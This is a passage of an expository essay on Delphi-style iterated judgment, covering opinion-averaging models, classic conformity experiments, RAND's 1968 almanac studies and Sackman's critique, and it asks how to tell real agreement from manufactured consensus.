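# When Repeated Rounds of Judgment Produce Real Agreement and When They Manufacture It

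## What repeated rounds do to opinions, and how to test the result

Iterated judgment procedures get a single answer from a group by asking the same question more than once. An organiser collects everyone's answers, shows them a summary and lets them answer again, until a stopping rule is met. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed around 1950 to pool expert opinion on questions that nobody could yet settle, such as when a new technology would arrive. Forecasters and medical panels use versions of it. Some versions now involve AI systems. Language models exchange answers and revise them, or a model drafts a statement for a group of people and revises it in response to their criticisms. Some proposals imagine such a process in order to work out what people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer.

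Groups usually agree more closely after repeated rounds of judgment than they did before. Sometimes this is a sign that the answer is good. But people also move closer together because they dislike standing out, or because they shift their estimates towards a number they have been shown. Their agreement then reflects what the organiser displayed more than anything about the question.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016) describes the general procedure. Participants are anonymous, cannot talk to one another, and all revise their answers at the same time. After each round, a central organiser gives them statistics on the others' answers (controlled feedback). The exercise can end after a fixed number of rounds, when people stop changing their answers, or when the group is close enough to unanimous. A panel that uses the last rule will always report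 agreement, because it keeps going until it agrees.

In this section, convergence means a fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next, whatever its cause. Agreement means that members give the same answer, which they may have done from the start. Accuracy means closeness to the truth, and a group whose answers are far apart can still have a median that is exactly right.

### Three people and a median

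Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value, which none of them knows, is 35. They answer 10, 20 and 60. The organiser reports the median, 20, and each person moves their estimate halfway towards it. They repeat this once.

| | Answers | Range | Median | Error of median | Error ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 60 | 50 | 20 | 15 | 0.3 |
| After one revision | 15, 20, 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 0.6 |
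| After two revisions | 17.5, 20, 30 | 12.5 | 20 | 15 | 1.2 |

Two rounds have removed three quarters of the disagreement but left the median exactly as wrong as before, so the spread alone would mislead a reader about how well the panel did. The lost disagreement might have warned that reader to be careful. At the start the truth lay well inside the group's range, but by the end nobody is above 30. The mean gets worse, falling from 30 to 22.5, because the one person on the high side has moved most of the way toward the rest of the group.

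If the organiser reports 50 instead of 20 both times, the answers move to 30, 35 and 55, and then to 40, 42.5 and 52.5. The range still falls from 50 to 25 to 12.5, exactly as before, but the panel is now converging on 50.

Manufactured consensus is convergence of this sort, which would have formed around whatever position the procedure presented as the group's. It can happen without anyone intending it. Real agreement is convergence caused by reasons or information that bear on the question, so a different summary would have brought the group to much the same place if the same reasons were still available. Sackman (1974) drew a similar contrast in *Delphi Assessment* when he accused Delphi studies of "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Most actual cases will be mixtures, and the example suggests a rough measure, which is the change in the group's final median divided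 by the change in the reported median. In the example, moving the reported median by 30 moved the final median by 22.5, a ratio of three quarters. A panel whose members had all checked a decisive piece of evidence should score close to zero.

Both definitions classify agreement by its cause, whether or not the answer is correct. If the true value had been 20, the honest panel would have agreed on the right answer by the same mechanism, but its consensus would still have been manufactured. The first-round median would already have been right, and the later rounds would have added only agreement.

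### Averaging is enough to produce agreement

The three people are following a special case of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks* (2017) traces the model to a practical problem: several experts each hold their own probabilities for the outcomes of some experiment, and they want one set of probabilities to stand for them all. In DeGroot's model, person *i* gives a fixed weight $A_{ij}$ to the opinion of person *j*. The weights are never negative and each person's weights add up to 1. Every round, each person's new opinion is the weighted average of everybody's old ones:

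$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard conditions under which this process must end in consensus. The network has an arrow from each person to everyone whose opinion they give weight to. It must be "strongly connected", meaning that the arrows lead, directly or through others, from any person to any other. It must also be "aperiodic", which rules out opinions that cycle forever; in a strongly connected network, it is enough that one person gives some weight to their own view. Under these two conditions, everyone converges on the same value, whatever their starting opinions. This happens because someone at the bottom of the range must be listening to someone higher, and someone at the top to someone lower, so the gap between the extremes keeps closing.

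None of these conditions requires the opinions to be true. The group settles on a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights (each person's "influence") depend only on who listens to whom. In Wolitzky's worked example, one person weighs all three opinions equally, a second splits her weight evenly between herself and the first, and a third keeps three quarters for himself and gives a quarter to the second. Their influences are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. With those influences, the people who said 10, 20 and 60 would settle on about 31.8. The same people with the same opinions would settle on 30 if everyone weighed everyone equally, and on 20 under the halfway-to-the-median rule.

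The median rule is in fact a slightly awkward fit for the theorem. The person at 20 never listens to anyone, so the network is not strongly connected. *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (2011) gives a condition that does cover it: consensus follows if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting opinion has reached everybody. Here the middle person's opinion reaches the other two in the first round, and that person ends up with all of the influence. (A median is not a fixed set of weights in general, because the person in the middle can change. Moving halfway keeps everybody in order, so here it does no harm.)

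Repeated rounds don't always lead to consensus. Two people who listen only to themselves will never agree, and Wolitzky mentions a variant of the model in which people ignore opinions too far from their own, so the group can split into camps. But a procedure that shows everyone the same summary comes close to being designed for consensus, so reaching it is weak evidence of anything.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examine when a group's consensus is also accurate. They assume that each person's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages out to zero. As such a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to nothing. If everyone listens to one person, they all end up with that person's initial error. Golub and Jackson also find that how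 quickly a group reaches consensus has no bearing on whether it reaches the truth. Their result on accuracy depends on the errors averaging out to zero. If everyone starts out too low by the same amount, the consensus will be too low by that amount, however they weight one another's opinions.

### Why people actually move

People do more than average each other's opinions, and their reasons for changing their answers matter. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational from normative influence, a distinction most later work relies on. Informational influence is taking what others say as evidence about how things are. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, and it may change only what a person says in public. Answers can also shift through anchoring, in which a displayed number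 or position pulls a later judgment toward it, whether or not it is informative.

Two older sets of experiments show these forces at work, the first with a question nobody could check and the second with one anybody could. A stationary point of light in a completely dark room appears to wander. The encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect* attributes this partly to tiny eye movements, which the visual system cannot correct for when nothing else is in view. In the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), nineteen people, each alone, judged 100 times how far the light had moved. Each settled into their own range, and their medians ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

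Sherif then had eight pairs and eight groups of three call out their estimates together in the dark. In half the groups, the members first had a session alone. In one of those pairs, the two members' median estimates were 6.81 inches apart at first and 0.34 inches apart after three sessions together. The pairs that began together agreed almost at once, with medians no more than 0.07 inches apart in the first session. When their members later judged alone, they stayed near the figure they had reached together, which suggests that they had come to see the movement that way and were not just being polite. Only about a quarter of the participants thought that the others had influenced them.

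The correct answer was always zero, and one group of three nearly found it. In their first session, zero was the most common answer for all three, and one of them had held up a finger between his eye and the light and noticed that the light never crossed it. Sherif thought that the group had formed around one person. Before the next session, the experimenter told them to keep still. The most common answer rose to 4 inches for all three and stayed there, even when they judged alone. This is a single anecdote, but it is an unusually clear case of an organiser unintentionally moving a whole group from the truth to a shared error.

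These experiments provide weaker evidence for anchoring. Some of Sherif's participants said they made their own anchors by comparing each flash with the one before or by treating their first estimate as the standard. In a later paper, *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), he reported that people whose estimates clustered around three inches moved up to five or six after the experimenter remarked that they were underestimating. The light had not moved, so this feedback was false. But a correction from an experimenter sounds like information, so the shift may owe as much to trust as to anchoring. A test that isolated anchoring would have to show participants moving towards a number they knew was meaningless.

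Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) found that people often yield to a group even when the question is easy. Each of 123 male students sat in a group, usually with seven to nine others, and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer, off by at least three quarters of an inch, before the student's turn came. The students erred on 36.8% of those trials, compared with 0.7% for 37 people who judged without a group. About a quarter of the students never erred, and six went along every time. Textbooks have emphasized conformity more than these results justify. *The Psychologist* reported that Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that none mentioned that 95% of the students had defied the majority at least once.

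Much of the effect came from having to answer aloud. When Asch let 14 students write their answers down, errors fell to 12.5%, even though nearly all of them assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Repetition added little. Over 36 consecutive wrong-majority trials, 19 students had an error rate of 37.6%, with no significant rise. This gives no sign that pressure builds with every round, but Asch's majority never changed its answers, whereas everyone in a Delphi panel can revise theirs and the range of answers fed back to them narrows. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) replicated the basic result in Bern, finding an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants were paid for correct answers.

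Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the informational and normative parts of this effect. Using Asch's lines with 101 students, they counted errors in the majority's direction, out of a possible 24. Students who sat face to face with the majority averaged 7.08. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button averaged 5.92, which Deutsch and Gerard attribute to informational influence. Some of this was probably still normative, because many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Other students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, although the prize should have given them a reason to trust their own eyes, and nearly half of them mentioned feeling obligated to the group. Students made the fewest errors when they wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, on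 a sheet that they would later throw away. They averaged below 2, whether they sat face to face or behind partitions. The first round of a Delphi study, where people answer before any feedback, may offer some of the same protection.

It can still be sensible to follow other people. Deutsch and Gerard compare other people's judgments to a measuring instrument that has always been right before, so anyone whose own eyes disagreed with it would have reason to think again. Girard and colleagues tested this idea with 52 students, who answered five questions ten times each and saw the distribution of other answers between rounds. They earned 10 tokens for a right answer, 6 for "I am not sure" and none for a wrong one. For one question, the experimenters announced that they had given somebody in the group the answer. A student who did not know it should then have admitted this, waited for a signal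 and copied. Students who began unsure were right about half the time by the last round, compared with about a quarter of the time for those who began with a definite wrong answer. But the students also influenced one another on logic puzzles, which they could have worked out for themselves, and the group's performance depended heavily on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how many people began with a confident wrong answer. Copying works when the people who give definite answers are the ones who know, but on a tricky question the feedback comes mostly from other people making the same mistake.

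This complicates the two definitions. Someone who sensibly trusts an honest median would have trusted a false one just as sensibly, so the result can be a manufactured consensus even when each step is reasonable.

### Tests that separate the two

The most obvious check is to ask questions whose answers the organiser can look up and the participants cannot. The organiser can then track the error and the spread from round to round, as in the table above. Norman Dalkey did this at RAND in 1968, when he measured how far the reported median and the true answer each pulled on people's estimates. This check exposes a group that grows more confident while staying wrong. It is less useful when the group is right, because a panel whose first median was close to the true answer will look excellent however it converged.

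Some improvement between rounds may come from second thoughts that people would have had anyway. A control group that answers again without feedback shows how much of the improvement this explains. Girard and colleagues included participants who were not connected to anyone else, and concluded from their results that extra thinking time was unlikely to account for better answers.

False feedback is the test that comes closest to the definition of manufactured consensus, because the organiser changes only the position presented as the group's and watches whether people follow it. If they do, the group could have reached consensus on a different position. This doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, since people may follow the group for good reasons, as just explained. The result also depends on how extreme the false position is. Asch's students who wrote their answers down never followed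 the majority to its most extreme errors, so a panel that rejects an absurd median might still have accepted a moderately wrong one.

Comparing private with public answers detects normative influence. If people say one thing aloud and write another, the public agreement is at least partly for show. Finding no difference is less informative, because Sherif's participants kept the group's estimate when they later judged alone, and anchoring and copying also affect private answers.

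The remaining test is to run a second group from a different starting point. If reasons are driving the convergence, the two groups should end up near each other. If they do not, the result is path dependent, meaning it depends on the starting point or the order of the steps. Sherif's experiments also showed path dependence. People who judged alone first never came quite as close together as people who began in a group. One pair of groups proves little, because their members may differ, so the organiser needs several groups, with people assigned to them at random.

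Organisers can't use the known-answer test or any measure of error on questions of value, because they have nowhere to look up the correct answers, even if such answers exist, as some philosophers hold. They can still use the other four tests, but the results are harder to interpret. On a factual question, a stranger's answer is at least weak evidence, but people dispute whether a value's popularity counts in its favour at all, so a move towards an invented majority is harder to defend as learning. If two groups start and finish with different views, nobody can say which of them went wrong, or whether either did. A group could also pass all four tests and still hold a bad position.

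Experiments have found conformity on political questions too. Franzen and Mader asked people in Bern five such questions, including whether trade unions should have more power, and found conformity of 38%, slightly above their figure for judging lines. They also describe an older experiment by Crutchfield, which asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Only 19% of people who answered on their own agreed that it may, compared with 58% of those who first saw a group apparently in favour. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, so embarrassment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but there were only 90 of them.

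Mallinson and Hatemi, in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, came closer to separating the effect of arguments from that of social pressure. They asked 58 people for an opinion on a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it face to face, 38% changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their view. But the discussions lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and people must have heard arguments in them as well as felt outnumbered, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point difference was conformity. A third group that read a transcript of the discussion, without facing the people in it, would have helped separate the two effects.

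## RAND's almanac experiments of 1968

The Delphi method began with a question whose answer nobody could check. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer, both at RAND, assembled a panel of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* describes the panel's task as estimating how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the final ones from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

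The report stayed secret for ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the exercise and gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The panel had moved towards a consensus, but Dalkey and Helmer had no true figure to compare it with. Dalkey (1967) conceded in *Delphi* that for questions of this kind, "all we can say is that opinions do converge".

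Dalkey and his colleagues designed the method to avoid three faults of committees. First, the person who talks most tends to sway the group, although talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Anonymous questionnaires keep that person from addressing the others. Second, much of the talk in meetings serves the members' own interests while appearing to address the problem. Dalkey called this "noise" and expected controlled feedback, in which the organiser passes on only a summary, to reduce it. Third, groups press their members to conform, as Asch had shown. The method therefore used a statistical group answer, usually the median of the last round. An organiser can calculate a median from any set of answers, so members don't have to agree, and every member's opinion still counts.

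The last two remedies work against each other. Using a median means the members don't have to agree, but the organiser also shows it to them between rounds, so they know the group's position when they answer again.

### Eighty-nine better, fifty-one worse

Dalkey's team needed questions with known answers to find out whether the extra rounds added anything to a simple median. In the spring and summer of 1968 they paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to estimate the kind of figures found in almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students did not know these figures, but they knew other relevant things. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) argued that this put them in much the same position as an expert who gives an opinion.

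The groups had between 11 and 30 members, and most sessions covered 20 questions. After the first round, the students saw the group's median and its upper and lower quartiles (the values that mark off the top and bottom quarters of the answers), then answered again. They received no outside information, so any improvement had to come from what they already knew. Their first answers to a single question often differed by orders of magnitude, so Dalkey mostly measured error by ratios, which treat an answer of twice the true figure as being as wrong as an answer of half of it.

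The answers moved closer together in the second round. The group median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. So 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate, which would be unlikely by chance, and none of the 11 groups had more medians that worsened than improved.

This is decent evidence that the second round helped, though not by much. On 131 of the 220 questions the median was no better than before, and Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive". Individual students improved far more than the medians did, mainly because those with wild first answers moved towards the middle, but that doesn't help an organiser who was going to use the median anyway. On questions where the first median was already very close to the truth, the second round made it worse on average. Dalkey suggested that it might be better to skip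 the second round on such questions, if an organiser could find a way to recognise them.

### Discussion, second thoughts and reasons

Dalkey also compared Delphi with several alternatives, but with much less data than he had for the main result. Most of these comparisons used 20 questions and one or two groups.

The first comparison with face-to-face discussion took place in the summer of 1967, with ten graduate students working at RAND. They formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of the questions by questionnaire and half by discussion. The discussions followed a strict format. A leader chosen by lot listed everything the group knew about the question, the group worked out several ways to reach an answer from that information, and then its members tried to agree. Dalkey had expected the discussions to do better, because people can pass on far more information by talking.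 The questionnaires produced the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7, but the difference was not significant in an analysis of variance.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered, saw the medians and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before answering a final time. Feedback improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4, while discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Because the discussion came last, it may have had less room to improve the median.

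Dalkey also drew on a dissertation by Robert Campbell, whose graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate than the other students' on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. This is the most lopsided result of the three, but the other students could use any method they liked, so it is hard to say what Delphi was being compared with. When the teams later met to discuss some of the indices, discussion worsened 7 of the Delphi teams' 9 forecasts and improved 6 of the other teams' 9. Dalkey thought that, on the whole, discussion made group estimates worse more often than it improved them. *Group Judgment Technology*, a later summary from a project he led, more modestly described the advantage of anonymous feedback over discussion as "a slight superiority".

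The comparison with rethinking matters more for deciding what kind of agreement Delphi produces. In 1967, Dalkey listed three possible causes of convergence: social pressure, second thoughts and information passing between members. He couldn't yet say how much each contributed. In an earlier RAND experiment, 23 people had answered 20 almanac questions with feedback between rounds, while 11 others simply answered the questions twice, without being reminded of their first answers. On all but two questions, the people without feedback converged about as much as the others, and their second answers were just as accurate. A fall in spread is therefore not necessarily a sign of conformity, since it can happen when people have nobody to conform to. But feedback did affect where the new answers fell. The middle half of them lay inside the old middle half on every question with feedback, compared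 with only 13 of the 20 without it.

The results of the 1968 experiments were more favorable to feedback. One group answered the questions again after 24 hours and another after half an hour, both without seeing anyone else's answers. The table shows what happened to the group median in these tests and in the test of written reasons, each covering 20 questions.

| What happened between the two answers | Better | Same | Worse |
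|---|---|---|---|
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| A day's wait, then median and quartiles | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Two rounds of feedback, no reasons shown | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Two rounds of feedback, the second with reasons | 8 | 1 | 11 |

Dalkey concluded that reconsidering answers without feedback did not help, and that the same groups improved once they received feedback. His figures support the second claim for only one of the two groups. After the half-hour group saw the medians and quartiles, 9 of its medians improved and 5 got worse. In the group that had waited a day, 6 improved and 6 got worse.

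The last two rows come from the one controlled test of sharing reasons. In the second round, students whose answers lay outside the first round's quartiles wrote down why. The organisers summarised these reasons for everybody before the third round. Most of the damage came after this step, when 4 medians improved and 8 got worse. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment gives no sign that reasons helped. It therefore doesn't support the hope that exchanging reasons will turn convergence into real agreement. However, the reasons came from students who were guessing, and only from those with unusual answers. Dalkey thought it natural that "piling opinion on opinion" would soon stop helping, and said that hard information might have a different effect.

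### Holdouts and swingers

The students' second answers depended heavily on the numbers they had been shown. The further a first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, up to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile. Many more students moved exactly to the nearest quartile than a general drift towards the middle would explain. Moving there is the smallest change that puts a student in the middle half of the group, and a quartile is not obviously a better guess than other numbers nearby, so the move looks more like an escape from being an outlier than like learning.

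As the earlier example of three people showed, the median stays where it is if people only move towards it. It shifts only when somebody crosses it. (In a group with an even number of members, the median is the midpoint between two answers, so it can shift slightly without this.) The students' medians moved on 140 questions, more often than not in the right direction, so something besides convergence must have moved them.

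To explain the improvement, Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be near the median and more accurate than the swingers'. He then showed that convergence alone improves the group's average if the holdouts start closer to the truth than the group as a whole.

Suppose the true figure is 26. The holdouts average 30 and an equal number of swingers average 10, so the whole group averages 20. The swingers now move towards the group's average, from 10 to 18. This raises the group's average to 24 and cuts its error from 6 to 2. The swingers moved towards a number they had been shown, without anyone learning more about the question, and this helped because the holdouts were closer to the truth. If the true figure had been 12, the same movement would have raised the error from 8 to 12.

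This model describes averages (Dalkey used geometric means, which suit answers that differ by large ratios), so it cannot explain why the medians improved. It also does not explain why the holdouts were more accurate. They may have known more, a possibility that later studies of forecasting panels tried to test. Or they may have been accurate only because their answers were near the median, which is usually closer to the truth than most individual answers.

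Dalkey thought that the model left something out even for averages. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second. He argued that convergence alone could never put a group ahead of holdouts who had started out ahead of it, but it can whenever the truth lies between the holdouts' average and the group's. In the example, the holdouts' error stays at 4 while the group's falls from 6 to 2, although the swingers have only converged.

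His other evidence is that, among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their answers more. He compared this to two physical forces acting on each student, one pulling toward the median and the other toward the true answer. The "pull of the median" was much stronger and almost hid the other pull for most answers, but he could detect both. He took the weaker pull as a sign that the group still had some information that the first answers had not expressed and the second round drew out, though he could not say how.

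That reading may be right, but some of the extra movement may come from the questions themselves. Two students who are equally far above the median can differ in their distance from the truth only if the median was further from the truth on one question than on the other, and students may have felt less sure of themselves on questions where the whole group was badly wrong. The count of 89 medians improved and 51 worsened is better evidence that the true answer pulled estimates towards it, since movement towards the median could not have produced that result.

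In one experiment, the students gave a low, middle and high estimate for each question instead of a single figure, and the organisers fed back the averages of these instead of medians. This group tended to guess too low, and a few high answers can raise an average, so the average was usually closer to the truth than the median. The students improved on 14 questions and got worse on 5, while a group that gave single figures improved on 7 and got worse on 1. Dalkey could not tell how much of this difference came from showing the students a more accurate number. A second group that gave ranges saw medians and quartiles, and it improved on 10 questions and got worse on 1, so asking for ranges may have been useful in itself.

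### Too much convergence

Before anyone had seen feedback, disagreement was a useful warning of error. Dalkey measured the error of each group median and the spread of the answers around it, both on a logarithmic scale. For a single question the two were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.26, but when he averaged over many questions, error rose roughly in proportion to spread. The students' average confidence in their answers also helped predict the group's error, even though an individual's confidence was an unreliable guide to that student's accuracy. Dalkey hoped that someone using a Delphi study could combine the spread and the average confidence to judge how far to trust the result.

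In the second round the ratio of error to spread rose, because the spread had shrunk more than the error had. If feedback halves the spread and cuts the error by a tenth, for example, the ratio rises by 80%, and a policymaker who still judges accuracy by the first-round rule will expect an error little more than half as large as the real one. Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, wrote five years before Sackman's attack on it that there was good reason to think "too much convergence has occurred".

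Even in the first round, the spread of the students' single guesses understated the uncertainty they expressed when asked for ranges. When Dalkey combined those ranges into one distribution for the group, it was on average three times as wide as the spread of the guesses.

It also could not reveal an error that everyone shared. *Group Judgment Technology* reports a general tendency to guess too low when estimating uncertain numbers. Taking the answer 63% of the way up the ranked answers, instead of the median at 50%, reduced the error by about 30% on Dalkey's logarithmic scale. An organiser could make this correction after a single round, whereas feeding back the median draws people towards a number that is likely to be too low.

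Dalkey wanted to reduce the median's influence on students' revisions without reducing their tendency to move toward the true answer. His first idea was to stop showing the median and tell each student only where their own answer ranked in the group. This would give them a reason to reconsider but no number to aim at. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this on 20 general-information questions and found it no better than showing the median and quartiles.

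In their other variation, they added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. This is the closest the RAND series comes to real agreement as defined earlier, because people changed their answers in response to information about the question. According to *Group Judgment Technology*, further experiments found that hard facts brought large improvements, though each extra fact added less than the one before. But the experimenters knew the answers to these questions. The organiser of a real panel has to decide which facts are relevant without knowing the answer, and a badly chosen fact could mislead the whole panel.

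### Can convergence show that a value judgment is correct?

By 1969, organisations were already using Delphi for questions whose answers could not be looked up in an almanac. A firm might ask its managers to list its main objectives and divide 100 points among them. Dalkey's experiments had dealt only with facts, and he acknowledged that most people saw no clear sense in which a value judgment could be true. But he doubted that managers who had just listed objectives would accept that any other list was just as good. They seemed to assume that there was a right answer. If there was one, he reasoned, the group's answer might be an estimate of it, much as a group's median answer is an estimate of the number of telephones in Africa.

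Dalkey proposed three tests of this assumption. First, the judgments should not be capricious. He suggested checking this by looking at the distribution of answers, because people who are asked again later may simply remember what they said. A flat distribution, or one that piles up at both ends, counts against there being a correct answer. Second, people should converge when they see feedback. Third, two very similar groups should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction from one round to the next. If most value judgments failed these tests, he thought, they would have little substance.

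Dalkey would expect to see all three signs if there were a correct answer. But they support the idea that there is one only to the extent that they would be less likely without it, and by that test convergence is weak evidence. His own experiments had shown that answers moved strongly towards the median whether or not the median was right. If a panel will converge around almost any plausible number, its convergence on a weight of 30 points for "customer service" is no evidence that 30 is correct. Dalkey counted convergence as a sign because people who are trying to estimate something should respond to the information in other people's answers. But they might also respond because they dislike being outliers, or because the managers of one firm have to settle on one policy.

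The best defence of the test is in a footnote to the same report, where Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little when they are expressing personal values, in the sense of "this is how I feel about this question". So convergence isn't automatic, and the test can give a negative result. But it seems to detect only whether people treat a question as having a common answer. They could be mistaken about that, and they could also keep to their separate answers on a question that does have a common one.

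The other two signs also have problems. Similar groups share an upbringing and a culture, so they can agree because of a shared bias. Two groups of students who both guess too low on almanac questions will tend to give similar wrong answers. A single-peaked distribution could likewise reflect what everyone in the group learned at school. A demanding version of the third test would use groups whose answers start far apart, or groups that see different medians, and check whether their answers still converge.

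Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, had two groups of UCLA students list and rate what they considered important in higher education and in the quality of life. The ratings mostly formed a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, so they passed the first test. *Group Judgment Technology* went further and concluded that most of the desirable formal properties of group judgment carry over to goals and priorities. That may be true, but the value of those properties had been established on almanac questions, where judgments could be compared with true answers. Dalkey and Rourke acknowledged that performance on factual questions varied so much with the type of question that it was unclear which type to compare value judgments with.

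### How convergence came to count as consensus

Christian Dayé, a historian of the social sciences, argued in 2018 that users of Delphi came to read convergence as consensus without justification. In a later book, *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, he attributes the method's survival to "epistemic hopes." In his account, people adopted and kept a technique that was not the best available because they wanted to do something good.

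RAND's own papers only partly fit this history. Dalkey and Helmer presented the bomb exercise as a way to obtain a consensus, but by 1967 Dalkey was writing that the method did not particularly try for unanimity and that some spread of opinion in the last round was normal. In 1969 he gave three reasons why people had still welcomed the pull of the median: they assumed that closer agreement meant greater accuracy, a narrow range is easier to use than a wide one, and a group is more likely to accept a decision when its members' opinions are close. Only the first reason concerns accuracy, and his measurements had undermined it. He also praised Delphi because participants accepted its results more readily than those of ordinary meetings. This helps an organisation that has to act together, but people can accept a manufactured consensus just as readily.

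The method spread much faster than the research on it. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) thought there might already have been more than a thousand Delphi studies by 1974, and listed "personal values" and "social goals" among the subjects. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a survey of the method's first 60 years, counted 19,831 journal articles, nearly two thirds of them in medical journals. Only 627 of the articles (3.2%) described or examined the method itself or gave guidance on using it. According to the survey, researchers often treat a Delphi panel's consensus as "evidence" to combine with other data when making decisions.

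## Experiments that fed panels false results

In 1974, five years after Dalkey published the almanac experiments, his RAND colleague Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using Delphi until experiments had established its principles. Sackman had examined about 150 Delphi studies and objected to almost everything about them, including their vague questions and choice of experts. His most serious charge was that Delphi panels don't reach real agreement.

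Sackman defined authentic consensus as agreement that a group reaches through "mutual education", in which members get more information, argue against one another and come to understand the question better. Changes of opinion that come mainly from seeing the group's statistics do not count. This definition is close to the earlier one of real agreement, but stricter, because it also requires adversarial argument. People who have each read the same decisive document can agree for good reasons without arguing about it.

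Sackman argued that reporting the median prevents authentic consensus. Panel members know that the organiser will publish the median, or something like it, as the panel's best estimate, so showing it to them in effect gives them the "correct" answer. Sackman compared this to Sherif's dark-room experiments, where estimates converged on a group norm within a few sessions. Delphi organisers usually find that little changes after the third or fourth round, and Sackman thought group suggestion explained both patterns. He also suspected that boredom played a part, and wrote that "even die-hards are inclined to yield" by the third or fourth round, when holding out could mean another pass through the same questions for everyone, themselves included.

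Sackman timed himself as a panelist in a Bell Canada study of home communication services. He answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the director that he had no confidence in the results. Someone who has thought so briefly about a forecast has little basis for keeping it when shown a different median.

The comparison with Sherif is weaker than it looks. If people halve the gap between them in every round, they close seven eighths of it in three rounds, whether they are responding to suggestion or to good arguments, so a similar number of rounds is almost no evidence about the cause. Sherif's participants were also exchanging impressions of a movement that did not exist, whereas Dalkey's students had some relevant knowledge, and their medians improved more often than they got worse. Sackman also objected that answers after the first round are not independent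 of one another. This is true, but it would also be true of answers given after mutual education, so the objection would rule out the authentic consensus he wanted.

### The replies of 1975

Helmer, who had helped invent Delphi, called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception (OBrien, 1978, *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*). The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. In it, Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point of Delphi, which was to help people form a considered judgment on problems too complex for any adequate model, not to collect scientific data. Peter Goldschmidt conceded that many Delphi studies were poor but said critics should not confuse a technique with its bad applications.

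Goldschmidt's distinction answers many of the report's criticisms, because an organiser can write clearer questions, choose experts more carefully and give them longer than 19 seconds, and still be running a Delphi study. But showing people the group's answer and asking them again is the technique itself, so the distinction doesn't answer the charge about the median. Neither does Coates's reply. If a panel's purpose is considered judgment, it matters even more whether its members changed their answers because they had thought something through.

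Sackman had not proved the charge, and he admitted that he was only suggesting that most Delphi results were unreliable. He relied on an analogy with Sherif, Dalkey's observation that statistics alone produced as much consensus as statistics with reasons, and a plausible account of how bored panelists behave. OBrien also describes the middle position of a writer named Twiss, who thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that nobody could entirely reject them, because RAND had published them. The obvious way to settle the matter was to show a panel a group result that it had not produced.

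### Nine goals for a new road

In *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) describe feeding false results to a transport planning class. The 21 participants considered an imaginary two-mile link between a city centre and its new northern suburbs. The possible routes threatened a park, a historic district and several neighbourhoods. Participants wrote down what the project should achieve, and the organisers sorted their 77 suggestions under nine goals. Everyone then rated the importance of each goal on a nine-point scale in four rounds. Between rounds they saw a chart of the group's ratings and the mean.

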